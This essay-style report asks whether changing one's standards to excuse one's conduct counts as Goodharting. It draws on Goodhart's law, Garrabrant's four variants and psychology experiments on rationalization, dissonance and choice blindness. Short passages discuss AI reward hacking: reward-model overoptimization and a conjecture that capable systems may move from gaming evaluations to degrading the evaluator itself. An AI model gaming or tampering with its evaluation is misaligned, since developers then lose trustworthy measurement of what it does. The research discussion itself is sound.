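# Whether Revising One's Values to Justify One's Conduct Counts as Goodharting

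## What Goodhart's law and rationalization are

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people pursue the measure itself. Rationalization is finding justifications for something one has already done or already wants to do. The two look alike from the outside because in both, someone gets a good score, on an exam or in their own conscience, without the thing the score stood for. It is less clear whether they are the same failure, because a person who rationalizes sometimes changes what counts as a good result, while Goodhart's law presupposes that this stays fixed.

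### From the money supply to the exam hall

The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. His account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes how central banks in the early 1970s began to use the quantity of money as a guide for controlling inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had had the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the banks had chosen, though some trouble was to be expected after an oil shock and a property boom and bust. At a conference in Sydney that July, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, traces the first reference to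 the law to his paper there on British monetary management.

Goodhart meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no theory. He later offered an explanation. People under control adjust their behaviour to meet the target. The authorities also want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own conduct, or ignore manipulation of the figure by others, in order to claim success. These officials are already close to rationalizing, since they both set the target and judge whether they have met it. But they are still responsible for controlling inflation, and an official who ignores manipulation is still failing to do so.

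Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, note that she was writing about examinations. *Goodhart's Imperius*, an essay that grew out of a class at the Center for Applied Rationality (a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning), describes a maths test that teachers have tuned until the 100 best students in a thousand do well on it and the other 900 do worse. Then it becomes the official test, and people study for it. By the tenth batch of a thousand, the top 100 includes students who lack the general skill but have got good at these particular questions. The teachers still want to find the good mathematicians, but they have become worse at it.

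Strathern uses "target" for the test score that people aim at. To avoid confusion, this report uses *target* for what an agent or its designer actually wants, written V, such as mathematical skill or low inflation. The *proxy*, written U, is the measurable or checkable stand-in that someone pursues instead. Goodharting is pursuing U so hard that it diverges from V while V stays the same. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law*, a reference page on a forum about reasoning and AI, credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with sorting the ways this can happen into four kinds.

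Researchers can put a number on "so hard" when they can check V directly. OpenAI explained how in an account of its work on models of the GPT-3 generation. Judging whether an answer is helpful takes a person time and care, so the company's researchers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human preferences, and they use its predictions as U. The simplest way to optimize U is to sample n answers and keep the one with the highest predicted score. As n grows, the selected answers drift further from what the model would ordinarily produce, by ln n − (n − 1)/n, measured in units called nats. With reinforcement learning, which can optimize much further, the researchers could typically reach about 10 nats on tasks such as summarization before V, the true objective, began to fall. Picking the best of n would need an n of around 60,000 to get that far. The researchers could tell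 whether V had risen or fallen only because they scored the first and last answers by the same standard.

### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

Motivated reasoning is reasoning whose conclusion depends on what the reasoner wants to conclude. Rationalization is motivated reasoning that supplies a justification for an act already done or already wanted. In Schwitzgebel and Ellis's philosophical account, *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (2016), a person favours a conclusion because of a factor, such as self-interest, that is poor evidence for it. That factor then biases the person's search for reasons but never appears among the reasons they give.

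Schwitzgebel and Ellis give the example of Dana, who gets a $20 bill in her change at a newsstand where she should have got a $1 bill. She notices at once and keeps it. She tells herself that the man is a fool if he can't hand out correct change, that she has been overpaying anyway because a couple of his papers were wet last week, and that surely almost everyone keeps change when the mistake is in their favour. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two checks. The first is whether she would be about as confident without the justifications she came up with, either finding others or giving up on justifying herself. The second is whether the same justifications would still look good enough to her if she didn't want to keep the money. For Dana, the first answer is yes and the second is no, since she would have thought it plainly wrong if she had watched a stranger pocket the $20. They offer these checks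 as symptoms of rationalization, not a definition, because even a determined rationalizer sometimes hits on a good argument. They also require a minimum of sincerity, so a deliberate lie does not count.

Ordinarily, a person uses their beliefs and desires to work out what to do. In rationalization, as the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020) describes it in *Rationalization is rational*, the person has already acted and concocts the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible. In his example, you shoot a man and conclude from this that he threatened you. People often adopt the beliefs and desires they concoct, and Cushman thinks this is useful on average, because much of what people do comes from instinct, habit and social norms, which carry information that explicit reasoning lacks. An infant who pulls back from a ledge by instinct alone can come away with the true belief that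 heights are dangerous.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis grant that rationalization has some benefits but think people would reason better overall with less of it. The disagreement leaves open whether inferring one's values from one's conduct is a fault, since it might sometimes be a way of learning.

### What can change when someone excuses an act

For example, a woman who earns £40,000 a year resolves to give away 10% (£4,000) but gives only 2% (£800). She then maintains that being generous requires giving only 2%.

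She could instead have excused herself by revising her beliefs about the facts, deciding, for example, that charities waste most of what they receive. She could have done this without changing her view of what being generous involves. Cushman cites psychological research in which people similarly thought a horse was more likely to win once they had bet on it.

Or she might have changed only the reason she gives. Clinicians often use "rationalization" in this sense. In *The Hierarchy of Defense Mechanisms*, a guide to rating patients' psychological defences, it means giving a plausible reason in place of a motive that an outsider can see and the person finds hard to admit. She says, and may well believe, that the boiler needed replacing, when really she wanted a better holiday. But she is claiming an exception to the 10% rule, which means she still accepts the rule.

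In the case as described, she changes the *standard* rather than doing either of these. A standard is the set of criteria by which an agent judges outcomes and its own conduct at a given time. V0 is her standard before the revision, and V1 is her standard after it. She is £3,200 short by V0 but has done everything generosity requires by V1, though the charities have received £800 either way. If she changed her standard because the new one makes her conduct acceptable, this is a self-justifying value revision. People also change their standards for other reasons, some of them good.

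A 2002 experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner, which Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe, comes close to this. Participants assessed college applicants, some with high board scores and mediocre school records, others the reverse. They then ranked how much each criterion should matter in admissions. Participants who had scored high on a measure of aversive racism (prejudice that most of them would presumably disavow) tended to give more weight to whichever criterion the Black applicant did badly on. Their weights followed from their verdict on the applicant, but it is harder to say that their standards had changed. They may have held those weights only while they needed to support the verdict, in which case the weights were a stated reason that looked like a standard.

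Real excuses often combine these. Dana uses all three as she walks away from the newsstand: a claim about wet papers, a complaint about the seller, and a rule about how the game works. Only the rule looks like a new standard, and she would drop it if a stranger were holding the $20.

### Two answers about the woman who gave 2%

On one view, she has Goodharted her own sense of justification. *Goodhart's Imperius* applies the law to a single mind: a man who wants to lose weight and finds high readings painful learns, without noticing, to stop looking at his bathroom scale. In 2017 a commenter on the essay extended the idea to rationalization. The commenter suggested that part of a person might want to save the world and use whether an action can be justified as a proxy for whether it does so. Another part wants to goof off, and produces an argument that goofing off is the best way to save the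 world. The commenter compared this to inventing candy and trading it for fruit with people who judge food by its sweetness.

In the giver's case, V is being generous and U is feeling justified. She found a way to feel justified after giving £800. This explains well why she adopted her new principle after the shortfall and why it required exactly the amount she had given, both of which are suspicious. Someone honestly trying to work out how much a generous person should give would need some luck to arrive at that figure.

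The other view is that the giver no longer has a fixed target to miss. The man with the scale still wants to lose weight, so he will be annoyed with himself when he notices what he has been doing. The giver, if she sincerely holds V1, has nothing to be annoyed about. Calling her a failure means holding her to V0, which she no longer accepts. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives step counts as a common proxy for health. Someone might start counting steps to be healthy and end up caring about steps for their own sake, which is an example of what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. A forum post, *Value capture*, similarly treats this as one mechanism behind Goodharting but importantly different from many instances of it, because the values themselves shift. The giver's case is even more unusual because she took her new value from her own conduct rather than from an external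 measure such as a step count or league table.

Defenders of the first view can reply that 10% was always a rule of thumb for a deeper aim, perhaps helping people who need the money, and that she still has that aim after the revision, even if she no longer consults it. This may be true of her, but they would have to show it, and she would probably deny it. The second view has the awkward consequence that anyone who lowers their standards sincerely and quickly enough can never fall short of them.

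The question matters for AI because researchers disagree about whether an AI with slightly wrong values would destroy what its designers care about once it optimized hard. Some cite humans as evidence that it would not necessarily do so, since people care about their relatives imperfectly but generally would not ruin their relatives' lives if they themselves became much more capable. If human values seem robust partly because people revise them to justify what they have done, that evidence should be reexamined.

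### What a judge of such a case has to ask

The order matters. If the woman only changed her explanation, for instance, there is no new standard to assess.

1. What was the target, and what was the proxy? In her case V might be the 10%, or being generous, or the good the money does.
2. Did her values change, or only her account of them?
3. If she was still working out what generosity asks, did her own choices, such as whom she talked to and what she read, push the result towards 2%?
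4. If she already had a standard, did she rewrite it, and did she do so because the new one made £800 acceptable?
5. Whose values should measure the change? The candidates include her own when she made the resolution, her own now, those she would hold after calm reflection, and those of the people who would have received the other £3,200.

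## Name the target and the proxy

If the woman who gave 2% used feeling justified as her proxy for being generous, rationalization looks like a fairly pure case of Goodharting, in which one part of a person games a test that another part relies on. This reading explains much about excuses, but it only works if both the test and what it is for stay the same.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a breakdown that optimization causes in the statistical relationship between the intended goal and the proxy used for it. For example, a basketball coach wants skilled players (the goal, V) and picks them by height (the proxy, U), because height and skill tend to go together.

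In *regressional* Goodharting, choosing for a high U also means choosing for whatever else raises U, so the tallest player in a league is seldom its best. In the simplest model, U is V plus random noise. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, a post on LessWrong, gives an example in which V and the noise are independent and vary equally. If an option then scores 4 points above average on U, the best guess is that it is only 2 points above average on V, though it may still be the best option available. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this effect. It also affects honest reasoners, since someone who thinks of five arguments and adopts the most convincing will tend to overrate it.

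In *extremal* Goodharting, the usual relationship between U and V may no longer hold at very high values of U. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 2.72 metres and needed leg braces to walk. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives a starker example. Let U be any whole number from 0 to 1,000, and let V equal U, except that V is 0 when U is 1,000. The two are almost perfectly correlated, but choosing the highest U gives a V of 0. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute the effect either to a model that was too simple from the start or to a real change of regime, as when a wind gauge reads too low beyond the speeds it can tolerate.

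In the *causal* case, someone raises the proxy U by some means other than raising the target V. A coach who puts the whole team in high heels gets taller players and more foot injuries, a problem that selecting tall players would not have caused. The plainest version in the paper is metric manipulation, where a teacher who wants students to learn edits their grades. The students know no more than before, and the grades are no longer useful for finding out what they know.

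In *adversarial* Goodharting, a second agent with its own goal exploits the first agent's reliance on U. For example, players who want a contract exaggerate their height to scouts. In *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an employer wants a working product but rewards lines of code, so a programmer who would rather slack off writes a script that generates useless lines.

Manheim and Garrabrant give a model of adversarial Goodharting. The regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus X, where X is anything that raises the score without serving the goal. The agent sees the metric first, then favours cases in which its own goal coincides with a high X. When the regulator later selects the cases with the highest scores, it selects the ones the agent favoured. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from "cobra effects", in which the agent acts because of an incentive the regulator created.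 The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, where the British offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras to collect it.

### A justification as the proxy

The 2017 comment under *Goodhart's Imperius* about the part of a person that wants to save the world and the part that wants to goof off gives an example of the adversarial kind. Garrabrant evidently wrote it. The comment describes three levels of Goodhart's law and refers to the writer's own mathematical treatment, *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*. A note at the top of that treatment points to an updated version, the taxonomy that Garrabrant published on 30 December 2017, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists.

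Garrabrant put the neglected bathroom scale at the second level, which became the extremal kind. Someone who avoids the scale is no longer in the circumstances where the number tracked their weight. He put rationalization at the third level. The goal of goofing off (W) competes with the goal of saving the world (V) for the same afternoon. Because the person relies on justifications (U), the part of them that wants W has a reason to produce justifications for it.

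This account is strong because U is normally sensible to use. Helpful actions are generally easier to justify than unhelpful ones, and a person can check a justification just by thinking about it, whereas checking whether the world is better off may take years. The account also explains why excuses so often fit the circumstances too well, as hers did. The part that wants W only needs an excuse that will be accepted, whether or not it is true about generosity.

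*Why Motivated Reasoning?*, another LessWrong post, describes the two parts as two planners. In its example, someone who has played the strategy game Civilization all evening knows at 10 pm that it is about time for bed, but thinks that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that another half hour won't hurt. The post attributes such thoughts to a short-range planner, driven by feeling, which searches for outputs it can feed to the rest of the brain to get something pleasant soon. In humans, the rest of the brain includes a long-range planner concerned with the future, reputation and what other people have taught us is good or bad, so the search finds thoughts that satisfy that planner. The post suggests that the long-range planner evolved recently and that the two have not had time to develop a good way of cooperating.

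The post offers the planner model as an alternative to the familiar explanation that people evolved to reason this way because it helped them negotiate with others. The social explanation works well in some cases, such as persuading a partner that it was reasonable to turn up two hours late. It fits less well when someone is playing Civilization late at night with nobody watching, or when people insist that they did nothing wrong even though an apology would plainly serve them better. The planner model covers the solitary cases too, and it closely matches Garrabrant's comment, with the long-range planner's approval as U, a sensible evening as V and another turn as W.

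### Whether the mind contains an adversary

Steven Byrnes, who writes about how brains learn, replied that motivated reasoning, which the post was explaining, needs no special explanation. He compared it to the "trait" of not being able to fly. In his view, people plan by searching for thoughts that seem good, and such a search leads by default to the strategy of not thinking about unpleasant possibilities.

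Byrnes (2023) gives a longer account in *Valence & Beliefs*, where "valence" means how appealing or unappealing a thought is. The brain tends to keep appealing thoughts and discard the others. Someone who wants to open a coconut holds on to the thought "and then the coconut will be open", and its appeal keeps them searching for ways to get there. Someone looking for flaws in their own design has to hold on to "and then the widget will fail", which is unpleasant, so they give up at the slightest excuse. The process that helps people find good plans therefore also protects bad plans from scrutiny. Byrnes allows an exception for anxiety, which can hold attention by a different route, as when a parent sits up imagining disasters because a child is late.

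If Byrnes is right, one planner in the mind doesn't have to be fooling another. That weakens the case for calling the process adversarial more than the case for calling it Goodharting. A thought's appeal would be the proxy, its soundness would be the target, and a hard search for appealing thoughts would still find some with little else to recommend them. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) still uses the same four kinds of Goodharting. Its review of the literature on proxies finds general agreement that the gap between proxy and target widens with optimization pressure and comes from the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends. An excuse can therefore exploit a weak test even if no part of the mind planned it.

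A reader of *Why Motivated Reasoning?* raised a case that favours Byrnes. Gamblers believe that their next lottery ticket is a good buy, and it is hard to explain how this belief serves their short-range planner unless the belief is itself the reward. Another reader thought the two accounts were mostly compatible, because the short-range planner could be influencing the long-range one in a brain that could not easily work any other way. That seems right, as the Civilization player does seem torn between short-range and long-range goals, but the gambler may not be.

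Scott Alexander suggested a third mechanism in his 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. After a lion mauls you, it is useful for your brain to make plans like "go to Lion Country" less often. It would be disastrous if your visual system learned the same way, because seeing a lion is also unpleasant and you would learn not to see lions. He therefore proposes that reward trains the parts of the brain that choose actions and mostly doesn't train the parts that work out what is there.

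Some tasks rely on both trainable and untrainable mental machinery. Someone who fears they are behind on their taxes has to open the budgeting program to find out, and pain can discourage them from opening it. If the whole task ran on trainable machinery, they could train themselves to believe that their taxes were done. Even if only 5% of it did, they could learn not to check. Alexander thinks political beliefs may work the same way. People have to choose which sources to consult, how far to update on each awkward fact and whether to make excuses, and comfort could shape any of these habits.

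Several of Alexander's readers objected that ordinary learning could handle the lion without a protected visual system, since being eaten is much worse than being frightened. In a follow-up post on Astral Codex Ten, he answered with the example of an investor who buys Bitcoin, checks the price every day and never sells. A green arrow feels good and a red one feels bad, and no more final reward ever follows. Yet nobody learns to see red arrows as green. He conceded that there could be other explanations. For instance, the visual system may only be able to learn broad principles, and changing them to flip one arrow would make the person's sight worse in other ways.

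In the planner model, the long-range planner keeps its requirements and the search finds thoughts that meet them, whereas in Alexander's account, how strictly a person checks may itself be a habit that comfort has trained. Shard theory, which describes values as learned influences on decisions, also has an account of rationalization. Byrnes and Alexander write mainly about beliefs, so extending their ideas to standards takes some care. Byrnes notes that most people don't fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. A giver who thinks 2% is generous faces no such consequence, so if anything a standard should be easier to bend than a belief about the weather.

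### How many excuses it takes

A fixed check can fail without getting any worse. Suppose that a person's check on excuses is quite good and lets through only one bad excuse in 20. If the excuses are independent, the chance that at least one of n bad excuses passes is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

The chance that at least one excuse passes is 5% with one excuse, 64% with 20 and 92% with 50. A fluent person could easily come up with 50 in an evening. This resembles the best-of-n sampling that OpenAI's researchers used, except that a person can stop at the first excuse good enough to pass. Someone who looks back only at that excuse will correctly find that it meets their usual requirements. By then they have probably forgotten the excuses that failed, which should have warned them.

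To keep the overall risk at 5% across 20 tries, the check could let through only about one bad excuse in 390. People make a rough version of this correction when they grow suspicious of a friend who gives a sixth reason for not helping them move house. They find it harder to apply to their own reasons, especially if they considered and dropped the early ones quickly.

The 64% figure assumes that each excuse passes or fails independently, which is probably too generous. A check that rejects "half an hour won't hurt" will probably also reject "forty minutes won't hurt". If all 20 excuses were the same excuse in different words, the chance would stay at 5%. Real cases presumably fall in between, so 64% is better read as an illustration of what search can do than as an estimate for any particular person.

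The other assumption is that the check stays fixed, which the psychologist Ziva Kunda doubted. She proposed that motivation affects reasoning through biased strategies for accessing, constructing and evaluating beliefs (Kunda, 1990). Biased access and construction supply more excuses, or better ones. Biased evaluation makes the check more lenient. If the check comes to let through 12% of bad excuses instead of 5%, 20 excuses give a 92% chance that at least one passes, the same as 50 excuses against the stricter check. An observer who knows only that an excuse passed can't tell whether the person tried many excuses or applied a lenient check.

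### One gift, two scores

The giver replaces her old standard completely. The old one can be written as V0 = gift/400, with the gift in pounds, so the promised £4,000 scores 10. The revised one is V1 = min(10, gift/80), which gives one point per £80 up to a maximum of 10. Regret is the score of the best option she considered, here giving £4,000, minus the score of what she did.

| Standard | Score for £4,000 | Score for £800 | Regret at giving £800 |
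|---|---|---|---|
| V0 = gift/400 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| V1 = min(10, gift/80) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

V1 does more than restate V0 in more flattering units. As Neth explains, decision theorists normally treat two utility functions as equivalent if one is the other multiplied by a positive number, with a constant added. V1 is five times V0 up to £800, but flat above that. V0 ranks £4,000 far above £800, while V1 ranks them equal. A change of units can't produce that difference, so she now has a different view of which gifts are better.

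V1 is still a real standard in the sense that she can fall short of it, as she would with a gift of £400, which scores 5. The 80 is suspicious because it is her actual gift divided by 10. If she had given £600, the same sort of revision would have produced min(10, gift/60), and she would have scored 10 again. If she scores 10 every time, nobody, including her, can learn from the score how much she gave.

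Neth's model of proxy failure shows why this matters for the label. Suppose we care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y, so that true utility is x + y. Resources limit us to combinations where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20, and neither x nor y can go below zero. We start with 3 of each. If we then maximize happiness alone, because beauty is hard to measure, we end up with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, and true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. (If we had started with 2 of each, it would have risen slightly from 4, so pursuing a proxy doesn't always do harm.) We count the change from 6 as a loss only because we use x + y to score both the start and the end. If we had stopped caring about beauty along the way, we would count the same change as an improvement from 3 to 4.25.

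Proxy failure is a relation between two functions, one of which must stay fixed. The table fixes V0 in one row and V1 in the other, but arithmetic can't determine which of them has authority over her.

### Whether the checker was fooled or changed

Suppose first that her target is generosity as V0 defines it, and the proxy is her sense of having an adequate excuse. If she persuaded herself that this year was a fair exception to the 10% rule when it wasn't, her checker wrongly passed the excuse. The checker's requirements haven't changed, and her regret of 8 would return if she saw the facts more clearly. This is Goodharting, whether or not we think there is an adversary inside her head.

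If the target is whatever standard she sincerely holds, she is not Goodharting. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires the relationship between a proxy and the optimizer's intended goal to break down, and she no longer intends the 10%. One can still call her complacent or think V1 is a bad standard.

If the 10% was only a rule of thumb for doing good with the money, V0 was a proxy, and replacing it with V1 is much like the teacher editing the grades. Her score went from 2 to 10 while the charities still had £800. This is a causal Goodhart effect, and changing the checker is a form of cheating. This holds only if she still wants to help as much as before, and some people doubt that anyone has a fixed target like this.

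Researchers who study AI systems can usually avoid this difficulty, because the target belongs to someone other than the system. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, an AI system with limited effort will put too little of it into qualities that its evaluation does not cover. They measure the loss by the designer's weights for each quality, which stay fixed. They also conjecture that beyond some level of capability, a system would move from gaming the evaluation (the "Goodhart regime") to degrading the evaluation itself (the "Campbell regime"). The second name refers to the social scientist Donald Campbell, who warned that the more a society relies on an indicator for decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the processes it monitors.

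*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, instead treats tampering with the evaluator as one more way to exploit the gap between the proxy reward and what developers want. Both usages work because tampering with the evaluator doesn't change what the developers want. But the giver is her own developer, so when she rewrites the evaluation, she may also be rewriting what she wants. In that case, no one still holds the original target unless one brings in the charities, her earlier self or a critic.

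Whether the revision counts as Goodharting therefore depends on whether something fooled the checker or changed it, and on which level one calls the target. It is best to name the level before reaching a verdict, because deciding that someone has done wrong and then picking whichever target makes it Goodharting is rather like revising one's values to justify one's conduct.

One episode can easily contain both. Suppose the shortfall lasts two years. In the first December she still accepts the 10% rule. She rejects 19 excuses, then accepts a twentieth, that the boiler has left her short and she will make up the difference next year. In fact, most of the money went on a holiday. She scores 2 by the only standard she has, but believes she has a valid exception. If a friend went through her bank statements with her, she would be embarrassed and might send the other £3,200.

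In the second December she has given £800 again, and she can't use the boiler as an excuse this time. Instead she concludes that generosity only ever required 2% from someone in her position. The bank statements no longer bother her, since she isn't claiming an exception. The first year's excuse got past her checker, but by the end of the second year the checker itself had changed. The excuse may have helped cause that change, because a rule is easier to give up once she has excused herself from it, though she could also have gone straight to the new rule.

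A single step can even both fool a check and change it. In a note meant partly as a joke, *Why Motivated Reasoning?* describes a Civilization player who has learned to spot the usual excuses. The player's short-range planner keeps searching until it finds the argument that motivated reasoning is good for you in the long run. If that argument gets past the existing check, the check will be easier for later excuses to pass.

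The giver presumably also had some idea of what counts as a good reason for changing a principle. If her argument for 2% was the one bad argument in 50 that got past that check on revisions, she Goodharted the check, even though by V1 she has nothing to regret about the gift. One could also ask what the check was a proxy for, since *Recursive Goodhart's Law* points out that any standard for judging results has Goodhart problems of its own. In her case, it may be enough to ask whether she would have accepted the same argument for 2% on the day she promised 10%.

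## Check whether the values changed or only the explanation

Nobody can go back to the day the woman promised 10% and ask her what she thinks of the argument for 2%. Psychologists can do something similar in an experiment by recording people's views, getting them to do something, and then asking for their views again. They have done this since the 1950s, and some of their most famous results turned out to be weaker than they looked.

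### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, then let each woman choose one of two to keep. When the women rated the appliances again, they rated the one they had chosen higher on average and the one they had rejected lower. Psychologists call this "spreading". For fifty years they mostly explained it by cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's theory that inconsistent thoughts are unpleasant and that people change one of them to feel better. Under this theory, a woman who has just turned down a toaster feels better about her choice if she thinks less of the toaster.

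Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), objected that a choice also reveals what the person already liked. In one experiment they discuss, four-year-olds chose between two of three stickers they had rated equally, and then between the rejected sticker and the third one. The children picked the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, which the experimenters took to mean that rejecting it had made them like it less. But suppose the children had slight preferences that the ratings missed. If a child picks A over B, only three orders of preference are possible: ABC, ACB and CAB. C comes ahead of B in two of them, so if the three are equally likely, we should expect children to pick B about a third of the time even if their preferences never changed.

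Chen and Risen offered a proof that Brehm's method has the same flaw. It will show spreading among people whose preferences never change, as long as their rankings and choices both reflect their preferences at least partly and the rankings are imperfect.

Suppose 100 people rank print A two places above print B, and then 75 choose A and 25 choose B. When they rank the prints again, those who chose A put it three places above B on average, and those who chose B put it one place above A. The group's average preference for A is unchanged, at (75 × 3 − 25 × 1)/100 = 2 places. But Brehm's method measures how far each person's chosen print gained on the rejected one, which is one place for the 75 and three places for the 25, who moved B from two places behind A to one ahead. The average gain is 1.5 places, although the second ranking may only have corrected errors in the first.

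Chen and Risen tested this on 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice. Half the students chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth before doing the second ranking, and the other half chose afterwards. Among those who chose before the second ranking, the chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one. Among those who hadn't chosen yet, the print they would later pick had already gained 1.75 places. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose, and the gains were 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), but choosing may still have had some effect of its own.

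Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), later showed that the theorem is incorrect as stated, although part of it can be recovered. Brehm's method is still flawed even without the theorem, because the students who chose last showed spreading. Other researchers redesigned the experiment to remove the flaw. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021), combined 43 of these redesigned studies, with 2,191 participants, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. They found no sign that unpublished failures explained it. But *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered experiment with real incentives that found no such effect in decisions about risk.

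So choosing something probably makes people like it somewhat more, at least in some settings. But they can like a print more without changing their view of what makes a print good. The woman could enjoy her holiday more because she chose it over the charities and still think that a generous person would have given £4,000.

### Saying what one does not believe

Conduct that people have reason to regret is closer to her case. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had Stanford students spend half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off, and another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then pretended to be short of an assistant and offered some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was really working for him, that the tasks were enjoyable.

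Festinger's theory predicted that the smaller payment would change opinions more. In the theory, total dissonance depends on D/(D + C), where D is the thoughts that clash with what the person said and C is the thoughts that fit with it. Having received $20 is a good reason for telling a lie, so it adds to C and leaves less discomfort to relieve. An interviewer who did not know which group each student was in then asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. Students who had told no lie averaged −0.45, those who had received $20 averaged −0.05, and those who had received $1 averaged +1.35.

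These averages come from 20 students in each group. Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the data from another 11, seven of them in the $1 group. Those seven included two who told the woman the truth and one who demanded her phone number so he could explain later.

The students had changed their opinion of the peg task. They had also just lied to a stranger, and could have made themselves feel better by deciding that small lies don't matter, which would have changed their standard. The interviewer asked about enjoyment, learning, scientific value and willingness to take part again, but not about lying.

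Later psychologists mostly varied how free people felt to refuse, instead of how much they were paid. The usual task also became writing an essay in favour of something the writer opposes, which researchers have since given to language models too. The experimenter reminds some students that they can refuse. Someone who could have refused has nobody else to blame, so according to the theory they have more to justify and should change their attitude more. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Its design followed a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had found a very large effect (2.4 standard deviations) with ten people in each group.

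In most of the laboratories, the essay argued for higher tuition fees. One group wrote it after being reminded that they could refuse, and another was told to write it. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into. Students who heard the reminder felt freer to decline the essay than those who were told to write it (6.50 against 4.44 on a nine-point scale). The table shows how far each group moved towards supporting higher fees, also on a nine-point scale.

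| Task | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Essay for higher fees, free to refuse | 1.00 |
| Essay for higher fees, on instruction | 0.97 |
| Neutral essay, free to refuse | 0.47 |

The effect of choice failed to replicate, but writing the essay still had a small effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. The writers did not end up in favour of higher fees. Those who had been free to refuse averaged 2.60 on a scale where 1 meant strong disagreement.

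The failed effect matters more for the woman's case, because choice connected the change to a need for justification. Students who could blame the experimenter changed just as much as students who couldn't. Both groups may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments, which Vaidis and colleagues say their experiment can't rule out. Students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the others, as Festinger would have expected. But among those who were free to refuse, the more uncomfortable students ended up less favourable to higher fees, so discomfort doesn't seem to have driven the change.

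Some critics replied that the instructed group didn't feel unfree enough, since its average rating was near the middle of the scale. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) accept that this was higher than in most earlier experiments, but note that nine earlier studies with still higher figures had been read as support for the theory. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that essay writers who felt freer changed their views more. Sleegers and colleagues answer that people with strong views may both feel less free when writing against them and change them less. They claim only to have cast doubt on one way of testing dissonance theory, not to have refuted it. None of the earlier experiments they list had been preregistered, and most had fewer than 25 people per group, so a large, careful replication that failed deserves a lot of weight.

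### Defending an answer one never gave

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) describes a way to get people to justify a position when they have no conduct to excuse. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

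The clipboard was rigged so that when the participant turned the page, a slip of paper carrying the original statements stuck to the back of the board, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now meant the reverse of what they had intended. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a switch "choice blindness".

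Among participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and 53% argued for a reversed position so clearly that three independent raters all agreed they were doing so. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals. People did notice more reversals on statements they had rated more strongly, but they still missed 31% of them when they had chosen 1 or 9.

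These people may have had no real opinion to begin with, in which case there was no V0 to revise. Hall and colleagues resist this explanation, since it would mean that half the Swedish population had no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. The ratings that people failed to defend were also, on average, more than two points from the middle of the scale. Participants may instead have had an opinion but trusted the form more than their memory.

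Hall and colleagues told participants about the trick immediately afterwards, so they couldn't see whether the new opinions would last. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week. Their participants answered questions about Swedish policy on a tablet, such as whether the state should take back control of schools from local authorities. The tablet then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Half only confirmed their answers, while the other half also gave reasons for them.

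Participants corrected only about half of the false answers. Their attitudes had shifted when the researchers asked again a few minutes later, and the shift was still there after a week. It was considerably larger among people who had given reasons. The first experiment had 140 participants, and a second with 232 gave the same results. Strandberg and colleagues note that an earlier study by other researchers, which used faces instead of political questions, found a change in preferences that was gone a week later. So how long the change lasts may depend on the topic.

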